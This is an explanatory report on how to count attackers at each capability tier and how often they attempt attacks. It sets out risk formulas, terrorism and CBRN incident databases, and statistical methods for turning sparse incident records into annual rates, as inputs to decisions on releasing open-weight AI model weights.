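# Estimating how many attackers exist at each capability level and how often they try

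## What is counted, and why it matters for releasing a model's weights

An estimate of attackers covers how many people, groups or states could carry out a given kind of attack and how often they try. Counterterrorism analysts and cybersecurity firms work with such numbers, and developers of artificial intelligence now need them too. A model that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone who means harm, so the developer has to decide who gets it. That decision is hardest for open-weight models, whose weights (the parameters acquired in training) anyone can download, run and alter.

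Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, developers mostly test what the model can do. They give it biology questions or hacking exercises, ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. They then set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, these are the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but it indicates risk only indirectly.

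Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a hypothetical trial which finds that a model lets ten more in every hundred science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory. How much this raises the chance of an epidemic depends on how many science graduates want to start one, which the trial doesn't measure. If none do, the added ability doesn't increase the risk from that group, but if a few hundred do, it increases the risk a great deal.

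### From a test score to a yearly harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a product: how often someone sets a harmful chain of events going, times the probability that the chain runs to its end, times the damage if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the first term into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes in a given period, because AI can act on the two separately. It may tempt more people to try, and it may let each of them work faster. That makes four factors. An analyst works them out for each threat tier, a class of actors with similar skill, money, staff and time, and adds up the results:

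H = Σ (Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ)

Here H is the expected harm in a year. For tier i, N is the number of actors, a is the number of attempts per actor per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a cyberattack before and after the release of a model that helps beginners most.

| Tier | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success, before → after | Harm per success | Yearly harm, before → after |
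|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 20 | 50% → 52% | $20 million | $1,000 million → $1,040 million |
| Organised groups | 60 | 30 | 10% → 15% | $2 million | $360 million → $540 million |
| Individuals | 100,000 | 4 | 0.01% → 1% | $0.5 million | $20 million → $2,000 million |
| All | | | | | $1,380 million → $3,580 million |

Before the weights are released, the individuals make 400,000 attempts a year, of which 40 succeed, and cause under 2% of the total damage. After the release, 99% of their attempts still fail, but they cause more damage than the states and the groups combined.

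If there are 10,000 individuals instead of 100,000 and every other entry stays the same, total harm rises by about 31% instead of 159%. The test result is a hundredfold rise in beginners' success in both cases. An error in the count therefore causes an error in the estimated increase in harm, and further testing of the model will not reduce it.

The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to compare help spread over many novices with help to one actor capable of a very large attack. Both can be measured by expected harm, but that doesn't fully answer the question, because a government may reasonably fear a single $2 billion attack more than 4,000 attacks that each do $500,000 of damage.

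The success rate in the formula has to be averaged over attempts rather than crews, so that crews that try more often count for more. Suppose nine of ten crews each try once a year with a 10% chance of success, while the tenth tries 91 times and succeeds half the time. The average crew makes ten attempts and has a 14% success rate. Multiplying the number of crews by those two averages gives 14 successes a year, but the expected number is about 46.

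For rare catastrophes, analysts often want the chance of at least one success instead of the expected number of successes. With n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a hundred attempts at 1% each give 63%. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cautions that its scores for individual attack methods describe one operation, and that many operations make a success somewhere more likely.

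A capability test bears mainly on p, which also depends on who is attacking. Evaluators may give a model five tries at a task or a hundred, and the realistic number depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang (2026) makes this point in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, after collecting every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. Many of the descriptions specify a level of education. Amazon describes an actor with "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft describes experts with doctorates. Magic is unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any attackers. None of the descriptions includes an estimate of how many such people exist, and Zhang notes that major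 open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions.

### Actors, pools and attempts

The unit counted is an actor, meaning a person, group or state body that could carry out the attack. Estimators can count any of the three, as long as they state which. Righetti counts individuals and groups of up to five people acting on their own behalf, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that had more than five members working on weapons of mass destruction.

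The capable pool is everyone in a tier who could carry out the attack if they tried, whether or not they want to. The active pool is those in the capable pool who are trying, or have tried within the period in question. The gap can be enormous. In Righetti's biological estimate, fewer than one capable person in a million makes the attempt in a given year. The gap is presumably far smaller for some kinds of cybercrime, because the work is profitable.

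Published models use the phrase "number of actors" both for people who carry out attacks and for people who could. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) mean the actors conducting a given type of attack. Righetti starts from everyone with a certain education and enough money, narrows that to those who could succeed, and then applies the rate at which they try. Both procedures are sound, but an analyst who combined Righetti's number of people with Murray, Quarks and colleagues' attempts per person would be wrong by a factor of millions.

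The count also depends on how "could carry out" is defined. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an online article from Second Thoughts, gives two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genome. The estimates fall from tens of thousands to fewer than a hundred once the definition includes expertise.

An attempt is a deliberate effort past some stated threshold. Righetti sets it at roughly a month of work towards a weapon. The threshold is harder to set for cyberattacks because so much of the early work is automated. For example, a hypothetical ten-person ransomware crew, which locks companies' files and demands payment, might scan a million internet addresses in a year, try to break into 500 machines, get inside 20 networks and collect five ransoms. Depending on which step counts as an attempt, the crew made a million, 500 or 20 attempts,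 and its success rate was five in a million, 1% or 25%. Multiplying the number of attempts by the matching success rate gives five ransoms in each case, so any of these definitions works if both numbers use it. But if the number of attempts comes from a company that logs scans and the success rate comes from one that investigates break-ins, the estimate for the same crew is 250,000 ransoms.

Real figures also differ in what they count. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and had plans to place millions of "implants", physical or digital. It also cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, though a count of states would include China as one actor.

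Modellers have to decide where preparation ends and an attempt begins. In some of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues treat reconnaissance and gathering tools as certain to succeed. A group that fails at that stage never launches an attack, so its failure lowers the number of attempts but not the success rate. An outside count of ransomware attempts fits such a model only if it also excludes preparation.

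### Two ways of drawing the tiers

For cyberattacks the usual scale is RAND's five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the full definitions from the 2024 report. Each level covers operations roughly comparable to, or less capable than, the following:

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access | Typical cases |
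|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
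| OC4 | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The scale classifies operations, so the same actor can appear at more than one level. A strong criminal group, for example, works at OC3 when it cares about the target and at OC2 when it does not. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that OC5 covers only a handful of operations in all. Murray and colleagues classify each actor by the highest level at which it would operate. This is reasonable, but an analyst who does so may mistakenly give all of a state's attempts the success rate of its best ones. It is safer to count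 the state once and divide its attempts among the levels.

RAND's levels are thresholds on a continuum, and they combine money, skill, staff and infrastructure into one scale, so a brilliant pair with no budget has no obvious place on it. OC3 also groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees, who have access and little else. RAND put these two quite different populations together because defending against either takes a similar investment, which makes sense for designing security but not for counting attackers.

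Estimates for biology usually divide people by scientific training. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million fall into neither group, counting only those who could pay for the equipment. Governments publish figures on degrees, so one can use official statistics to estimate the size of each tier, although the worldwide totals are still extrapolated from American data. Training also corresponds to laboratory skill, which many specialists regard as the main obstacle. It doesn't measure determination, and Righetti acknowledges that one could sort people by drive or wealth instead. The less trained groups get so much attention because they are so large. If one more person in every thousand of the 200 million could succeed, that would add 200,000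 capable people, more than the whole first group.

Those tiers cover individuals and very small groups. Righetti has a separate scale of teams and budgets for organised programmes, from up to five non-experts with at most $1 million to world-class, probably state-backed teams with as much as $10 billion. A complete estimate for biological attacks would need both the tiers and this scale.

### What open weights change

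*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. The training data and code may stay private. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, so the yearly harm in the formula recurs for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

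A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse or suspend customers, but releasing the weights gives every tier of attacker access at once. It also weakens the model's built-in refusals, because users can remove them with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this. Tse and colleagues note that modifying and running the largest models also takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

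Both points are true of the person who removes the safeguards, but counting such people is of limited use, because one professional team can do the work and post the modified model for ordinary users to download. The individuals' row of the table therefore depends on whether anyone will do this. For a popular model, it seems safest to assume that someone will. Murray and colleagues make the same assumption in their cyber estimates, in which attackers have the model's full capabilities.

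The relevant figure for a release is uplift rather than the total. Uplift is the formula's result with the model minus its result without it, which is the baseline. An attacker who would otherwise have used an older open model, or tricked a closed one, adds little to the difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and says it remains unclear how much risk they add by comparison. If defenders also use the weights to find and repair flaws, the success rate may fall for every tier, which is one reason a real estimate could be lower with the model than without it.

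Finally, releasing a model's weights makes attempts harder to count. A company that hosts its model can look for suspicious requests and link them to accounts, which gives it at least a partial count of attempts. It can't do this for copies that people run on their own machines. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and tracking the altered versions that people post in public, but they concede that these do not close the gap. These signals also arrive only after the decision to release, which is irreversible. Estimates of N and a have to be ready before that decision, and most of them have to come from records unrelated to the model.

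## Databases of terrorist attacks and plots

Databases of terrorist incidents are the obvious place to start for violent attackers. The best known, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), lists more than 200,000 attacks worldwide since 1970. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains it.

Each entry is a single attack. If four truck bombs explode almost together in different parts of a city, START records four incidents, even if one group planted them all. If hijackers land a plane and shoot two policemen at the airport, START records one incident, because the hijacking is still going on. The number of entries therefore doesn't give the number of actors, and an analyst who wants attempts per actor has to group the entries by perpetrator first.

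### How an attack gets into the GTD

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) describes the procedure in use since 2012. Keyword filters reduce more than a million news articles a day, on every subject, to about 400,000 a month. Other software then removes duplicates and picks out the articles that probably describe attacks. Researchers read 8,000 to 16,000 articles a month and decide which incidents qualify. At least one independent and reliable source must document each incident, so the database undercounts attacks in places where such sources are scarce.

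To qualify, an incident must be intentional, it must involve violence or an immediate threat of violence (damage to property is enough), and the perpetrators must not be a state. It must also meet two of three further conditions:

- The attackers have a political, economic, religious or social goal. Profit alone doesn't count.
- They mean to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
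- The act falls outside legitimate warfare, for example because it targets civilians.

These rules exclude state operations. They would also exclude an ordinary ransomware crew, since it wants money and uses no physical violence. The GTD is therefore little help with two of the groups that matter most in cyber risk.

The database includes borderline cases but flags them as doubtful, and users can filter on this flag for attacks after 1997. Careful analysts can therefore get different totals from the same data, depending on whether they count these cases.

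START includes failed attacks but not plots. The attackers have to be "out the door", on their way to the attack. A bomb that doesn't go off counts, and so does an arsonist whom the police stop before the fire starts, but planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not. This rule works tolerably for bombings and shootings but badly for biological weapons, because so much of the effort comes before anyone sets out. Someone who spent a year trying and failing to make a virus would never appear in the GTD, whereas Righetti would count that person as making an attempt after about a month.

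"Success" also needs careful interpretation. START judges it by an attack's tangible effects and ignores the attackers' larger aims. Righetti instead uses deaths as a rough measure of terrorists' competence, and finds that only about 25% of the GTD's attacks in Europe and 11% of those in the United States killed anyone. This measure assumes that most attackers were trying to kill, which is doubtful for the many who target buildings and vehicles.

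### Breaks in the series

Four organisations have collected the data in turn. Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security firm, recorded attacks on index cards as they happened from 1970 to 1997. Two research institutes followed. According to START's *Using GTD*, the attacks of 1998 to 2007 were recorded retrospectively, after some of the news sources had disappeared. START's own staff took over starting with the attacks of November 2011 and automated much of the search.

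START warns that changes in the level of attacks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012 may partly come from these handovers. For instance, better software accounts for some of the dramatic rise in the worldwide total in 2012. A trend fitted across any of these dates therefore partly reflects changes in method.

The year 1993 is missing because someone lost the cards before START received the collection. Researchers later tried to rebuild the year from old news reports but found sources for only 15% of the estimated number of attacks, even though these attacks had been carried out and a security firm had recorded them at the time. Any history of plots compiled from archives decades later could also miss many of them.

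The data now end in 2020. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, funding for collection ran out after staff had gathered part of the 2021 data, and the centre is still looking for money to restart. Collection had already stopped for several months in 2020, until short-term German and British funding allowed START to finish the data for the first half of that year. As American federal support shrinks, START is also considering charging for data it used to give away.

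The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) has more recent figures. It relies on TerrorismTracker, a database from the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly that covers incidents reported in open sources since January 2007. WITS, an older US government database, recorded nearly 80,000 attacks between 2004 and 2011, according to HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism*. START advises against comparing the GTD directly with other collections, because differences in definitions, sources and methods would make the results misleading. The same problem applies to extending the GTD with data from either database.

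### Europol's count of foiled plots

Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes an annual count of attacks that includes plots the authorities stopped. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks for 2025, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and 20 were foiled. The completed attacks killed six people. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks for 2024, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled.

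The 2025 attacks divide by ideology as follows:

| Type | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 9 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Right-wing | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Other or unspecified | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 22 | 3 | 20 | 45 |

Counting foiled plots, jihadists made twice as many attempts as left-wing and anarchist attackers. Without those plots the order reverses, with 9 jihadist attempts against 12 left-wing and anarchist ones. START's rule would give a result in between, because the police may have caught some of the foiled attackers when they were already on their way.

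The same pattern held from 2023 to 2025, when the authorities foiled 42 of 62 jihadist attacks but only 1 of 65 left-wing and anarchist ones. Perhaps the police watch jihadists more closely, or perhaps setting fire to a company's vehicles takes so little preparation that the police have hardly anything to interrupt. Either way, a count of foiled plots depends on police work as well as attackers' behaviour, so better surveillance can raise the recorded number of attempts while the true number stays the same.

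Europol's data also depend on national law, because Europol uses each member state's own classification. Europol gives the example of the Com network, a loose collection of online groups whose members hack, extort and in some cases stab or kill. Several states have treated some incidents linked to the network as terrorist offences, but other violent acts by its members may have been recorded as ordinary crime.

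Databases can even count attacks in the wrong year. Europol's total of 120 attacks for 2023 includes 26 separatist attacks that took place in 2021 and 2022 but that France reported late. Without them, the 2023 total is 94, and the fall to 45 in 2025 is about half rather than nearly two-thirds.

Europol also reports arrests, which rose from 449 in 2024 to 486 in 2025 while attacks fell. Arrests are a poor measure of attempts because only about 96 of the 486 people were suspected of committing or preparing an attack, based on adding up the listed offences. Most of the others were suspected of offences such as spreading propaganda, belonging to a terrorist organisation or raising money for one.

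### Collections on CBRN weapons

Most attacks in general terrorism counts are stabbings, bombings, arson and shootings. Researchers keep separate collections for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and these include much earlier stages of an attack.

The main database is START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. It contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024, with 106 variables, according to START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) explains that the database's predecessor covered only incidents with an ideological motive, from plots to the use of an agent. Criminal cases now have a separate database, described in START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025).

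Righetti treats the events as attempts to obtain a weapon, and counts an attempt as successful if the perpetrator obtained one:

| Cases included | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN weapons, all actors | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| All CBRN weapons, individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological weapons, all actors | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological weapons, individuals only | 48 | 10 | 21% |

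The total is 12 lower than START's, possibly because the two come from different versions of the database. The success rates don't measure use, since a person can obtain an agent and never manage to harm anyone with it. They are also probably too high because, as Righetti notes, successes are easier to observe than failures.

Elsewhere in the same report, Righetti cites this database for 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. This is lower than the 130 or the 48 in the table because, according to an appendix, it counts only the cases among the 48 that the database doesn't label as toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, such as ricin. They can kill, but they can't reproduce or pass from one person to another, so it makes sense to leave them out when estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic and to keep them when estimating the risk of poisonings.

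Righetti then narrows the count to people with roughly a bachelor's-level education. Education is unknown in about half the cases, and where it is known, at least half the people seem to have had an undergraduate education or more. Righetti takes half of all 13, which gives 6.5. If exactly half of the known cases qualify, the real figure could be anywhere from about 3 to about 10, depending on how many of the unknown cases also qualify.

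The count of biological attempts therefore falls from 130 to 6.5, a factor of 20, without any disagreement about what happened. Each filter is defensible, but the sentence that gives the figure of 13 doesn't mention that it excludes toxins and covers only individuals. An analyst who took the 13 as a count of all biological plots would undercount them by a factor of ten.

Toxins account for 35 of the 48 individual cases, so the 21% success rate mainly reflects attempts to obtain toxins. It is weak evidence about how often someone would succeed in obtaining a virus.

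It is harder to estimate how many of these people would have wanted a contagious agent if they could have had one. Rose Hadshar, who built a separate database of organisations that pursued CBRN agents, judged case by case for Righetti whether each organisation would have wanted one. She estimates about 2.5 relevant cases between 1970 and 2024, based on one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six weaker ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Aum is too large to meet Righetti's definition of a lone attacker, so this estimate uses the motives of organisations as a guide to those of individuals. That may be unavoidable with so few cases, but it mixes counts of organisations with counts of individuals.

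Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), a survey of twentieth-century cases, includes people who were interested in a biological weapon, even if they never acquired one. Righetti takes from it 14 cases of interested terrorists, eight of whom acquired a weapon. The survey also covers threats. For example, a Chechen separatist leader said he would obtain biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners.

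Carus lists 14 terrorists interested in a weapon over a century, while the Maryland database lists 130 attempts to get one in about 35 years, even though interest should be more common than attempts. Growing interest and better news archives may explain some of this, but the two collections clearly use different criteria for inclusion. The share who acquired a weapon is 57% in Carus and 20% in the Maryland database. Righetti regards the 57% as an overestimate. Fourteen cases are too few for a stable percentage, and a survey that misses people who were briefly interested and gave up will make acquisition look easier than it was.

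Tin and colleagues (2022) study the last stage, attacks that terrorists carried out. Righetti cites them for the claims that such attacks have been very rare and that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. The second claim is true only if "infectious" means contagious, because the anthrax letters of 2001 contained a living bacterium that infects people but doesn't normally spread between them. An analyst concerned with epidemics would therefore count no past successful uses, while one concerned with biological attacks in general would count at least one.

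### People missing from the records

All these databases record events such as attacks and plots, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the capable pool. They don't include, for example, a virologist who could make a dangerous pathogen but never considers doing so. They cover only part of the active pool.

The databases mostly miss plots that people abandoned or kept secret. Righetti finds only three events in the Maryland data that count as "proto-plots", the earliest stage, and considers that too few to be credible. Plots go unrecorded partly because American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop themselves, and agencies sometimes prefer not to publicise a case. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of attempts involving ricin in the United States is more than thirty times the public count.

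A database made up largely of people who persisted or got caught underrepresents those who dropped their plots. Many of them presumably stopped because the plot turned out to be too difficult, and a capable assistant might have kept them going. This gap matters for a decision about releasing a model because these are the people whose behaviour AI is most likely to change.

The data for recent years are also incomplete. Righetti cites Smith and colleagues (2015), who found that the average lone attacker went 1,900 days between the first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. It isn't clear how much the lone attackers were doing in that time. But if a plot typically takes five years to come to light, any count of individuals will be too low for the latest five years and will rise as arrests and trials reveal older plots.

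### Assigning tiers afterwards

Most entries don't show how capable the perpetrator was. In the GTD, START records details such as the group's name, whether the attackers were unaffiliated individuals, and the weapon, but these are only indirect evidence of skill and money. For CBRN cases, START also has an actor database with details of people's education and experience, drawn from open sources. Otherwise researchers have to infer the capability level, usually from the group's size, its members' education or the weapon.

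Group size is the easiest indicator to find, and it separates individuals from organisations reasonably well. It is less useful for ranking organisations, so Righetti's scale for biological threats adds training and budget. The budget bands overlap, however. Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, which fits both a "somewhat capable" group ($1 million to $100 million) and a "moderately capable" one ($10 million to $1 billion), so its classification has to depend on its staff and facilities. By spending alone, it would rank above South Africa's state biological weapons programme, which cost about $30 million.

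The classification also depends on whether the analyst counts the organisation's income or the cost of the plot. Al-Qaeda had an estimated income of $30 million a year but spent only about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001. That cost falls within Righetti's budget range for one to five individuals, although al-Qaeda was far larger.

Education is more relevant to biological risk, but it is missing from half the records, so the result depends on how the analyst treats the unknowns. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the known cases, which may be wrong because reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

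Databases nearly always record the weapon, but it is the least reliable guide to an attacker's capability. In 2025 lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in Europol's count, nine of them with a blade. A knife attack shows only the minimum an attacker is capable of, so an engineer who uses a knife looks the same in the data as someone with no training.

Inferring the tier from the weapon also makes the reasoning circular. If people are classed as experts when they obtained a pathogen and as novices when they didn't, experts will appear to succeed every time and novices never, whatever their true success rates. An analyst who wants success rates by tier has to sort people by their characteristics before the attempt, such as their training, job and number of collaborators, and keep a separate category for people whose background is unknown.

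## Turning a handful of incidents into an annual rate

Once an analyst has decided which recorded cases to count, the rate is the number of cases divided by the exposure, which is the number of years or person-years the record covers. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so a million people observed for ten years make ten million person-years. The analyst needs to do little else if there are thousands of cases. But if there are only two, one more would raise the rate by half, so the analyst also has to work out which other rates could easily have produced the same record.

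### Two events, or none

The usual tool is the Poisson model. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate:

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

Here λ is the rate, T is the exposure and k is the number of events, so λT is the expected number of events.

For people with science or engineering degrees, Righetti uses a count of two attempts at a deliberate epidemic in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year. If the true rate were half that, the expected number of attempts would be 1, and a record this long would still contain two or more 26% of the time. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which two or more attempts would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Those rates correspond to 0.24 and 7.2 expected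 attempts, so the interval runs from about 0.0012 to 0.036 attempts per million people per year, a 30-fold range.

The interval allows only for chance and treats both inputs as known. Righetti's count of two attempts is partly a judgement, because it assumes that undocumented cases, which would raise the number, roughly cancel out the fact that engineering a virus is a very specific ambition, which would lower it. The exposure of 200 million person-years is also an estimate. It implies an average of about 6.7 million graduates over 30 years, and doubling that number would halve the rate.

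When there are no events, simple division gives a rate of zero, which is rarely a sensible estimate. The Poisson chance of seeing no events is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The highest rate reasonably compatible with no events is therefore about 3/T, known as the rule of three. Thirty years without an attack are still compatible with a rate of up to 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade. Lowering that limit to one a century would take 300 years without an attack. If there had been no attempts in Righetti's 200 million person-years, the upper limit would be 0.015 per million, which is higher than the 0.01 estimated from two attempts.

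*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) uses the example of presidential assassinations. No American president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on that record alone would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Three presidents were assassinated in that time. The rule of three works better here because it gives an upper limit on the rate instead of assuming the rate is zero. After 75 years without an assassination, the limit is 3/75, or 0.04 a year. At that rate, the expected number in 40 years is 1.6, and the chance of three or more is about 22%.

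### Starting from a prior

An analyst usually knows something besides the record, such as how often people attempt comparable crimes. Bayesian statistics brings this in through a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates that the analyst sets before looking at the data. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It acts like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b million person-years, with an average rate of a/b. After k real events in T million person-years, the updated distribution is another gamma with parameters a + k and b + T, and its average is:

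(a + k) / (b + T)

The table applies three priors to a record of 200 million person-years. The neutral prior is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who want the data to have more influence than the prior. The high prior has a mean of 0.1 per million, the rate Righetti takes from plots against American presidents, and the low prior has a mean of 0.001 per million. The weights on the high and low priors are invented.

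| Prior | Equivalent earlier record | Rate per million after 0 events | After 1 event | After 2 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Half an event, no exposure | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 |
| High | 2 events in 20 million person-years | 0.0091 | 0.0136 | 0.0182 |
| Low | Half an event in 500 million person-years | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0036 |

With no events, the high prior gives a rate about 13 times that of the low prior, and with two events it is still five times as high. If the record were ten times as long and contained 20 events, the two rates would differ by only about a third. The low prior has so much influence because it adds the equivalent of 500 million person-years of imaginary data, more than twice the real record. Analysts who publish a Bayesian estimate from a few events should therefore state how much imaginary data their prior adds.

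The neutral prior with two events gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.032, close to the exact interval. The Bayesian version is more practical because it yields a full distribution that an analyst can use in the rest of a risk calculation, and it never gives a rate of exactly zero.

### Attacks that come in waves

Both methods assume that attacks are independent and that the underlying rate is constant. Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, checked this against GTD data for Indonesia, including what is now Timor-Leste. The data include 250 attacks over the 2,557 days from 1994 to 2000. A Poisson model with that average predicts 227 days with exactly one attack and almost none with three or more, but 130 days had one attack and 12 had three or more, including one with 36. The days with attacks were also more clustered than a long-term trend and the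 seasons could explain.

Porter and White therefore used a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026) gives the basic form:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ)

Here μ is the baseline rate, and φ is the extra risk at time t from one earlier event at time tⱼ. The sum runs over all earlier events.

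In the Indonesian model, the chance of an attack on a given day is about 1.2% when no earlier attack is raising it. Each day with an attack leads to about 0.89 further attack days, half of them within 16 days. The baseline alone would have produced about 31 attack days in the seven years, but there were 158. The self-exciting model predicted the attacks of 2001 to 2007 better than any model with only a trend and seasonal effects.

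With this much triggering, a Poisson interval for the average rate is much too narrow. In a long series where each event triggers an average of 0.89 others, the standard error is 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine, times the Poisson value. Two events are too few to measure triggering, but if the second of Righetti's two attempts had copied the first, the record would contain only one independent start. The 95% interval for the rate of such starts would then run from 0.00013 to 0.028 per million, a factor of about 220.

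A good fit doesn't prove that attackers copy one another, because a war or political crisis can motivate many people at once and produce the same bunching. Porter and White accept that outside events may explain part of the pattern. The explanation affects forecasts, since copying implies a surge after any prominent attack, whereas a political cause implies one only while that cause lasts.

Evidence that attacks cluster goes back decades. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025), which models attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan, cites work that found contagion in international terrorism as early as 1968–1974. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. COVID-19 doesn't seem to have increased al-Qaeda's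 or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons, though it was an obvious potential trigger.

Using 0.89 for another country or kind of attack would also be a mistake. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), the parameters of these models vary by region and can change over time, as they did for bombings in Northern Ireland.

### How often and how deadly

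The rate of attacks is separate from h, the harm per attack in the formula for yearly harm. Past averages are a poor guide to h because a few attacks cause so many of the deaths. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, death tolls roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, so attacks become about 25 times as rare with each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll.

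Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001, which had a reported toll of 2,749. They removed that attack from the data, drew thousands of random resamples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each. With a power law, each deadly attack had about 2.7 chances in 100,000 of being that large, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one such attack over the whole period. Two other curves that fit the data about as well gave 11% and 19%. When they also let the power law's starting point vary, the estimate was 35%, with a 90% interval of 18% to 67%.

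The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of the 2001 attack on New York between 2012 and 2021 as 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000. The forecast therefore depended more on the assumed number of attacks than on the choice of curve.

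These estimates treat death tolls as independent draws from an unchanging distribution, an assumption that Clauset and Woodard don't expect to hold over very long periods. They also combine attacks with all types of weapons. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but there have been too few to affect the curve much, so an analyst can't use it to estimate deaths from a deliberate epidemic.

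### Attempts missing from the record

All these calculations start from recorded cases. If only a fraction q of attempts is recorded, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by q, but a list of incidents alone is not enough to estimate q.

In Righetti's ricin example, the public count is about eight incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but the specialists who dispute it put the true figure above 10 a year. Eight events in 25 years give an exact 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.63 a year, and the specialists' minimum is about 16 times the upper end. If they are right, the interval is far too low because it doesn't account for incidents missing from the public count.

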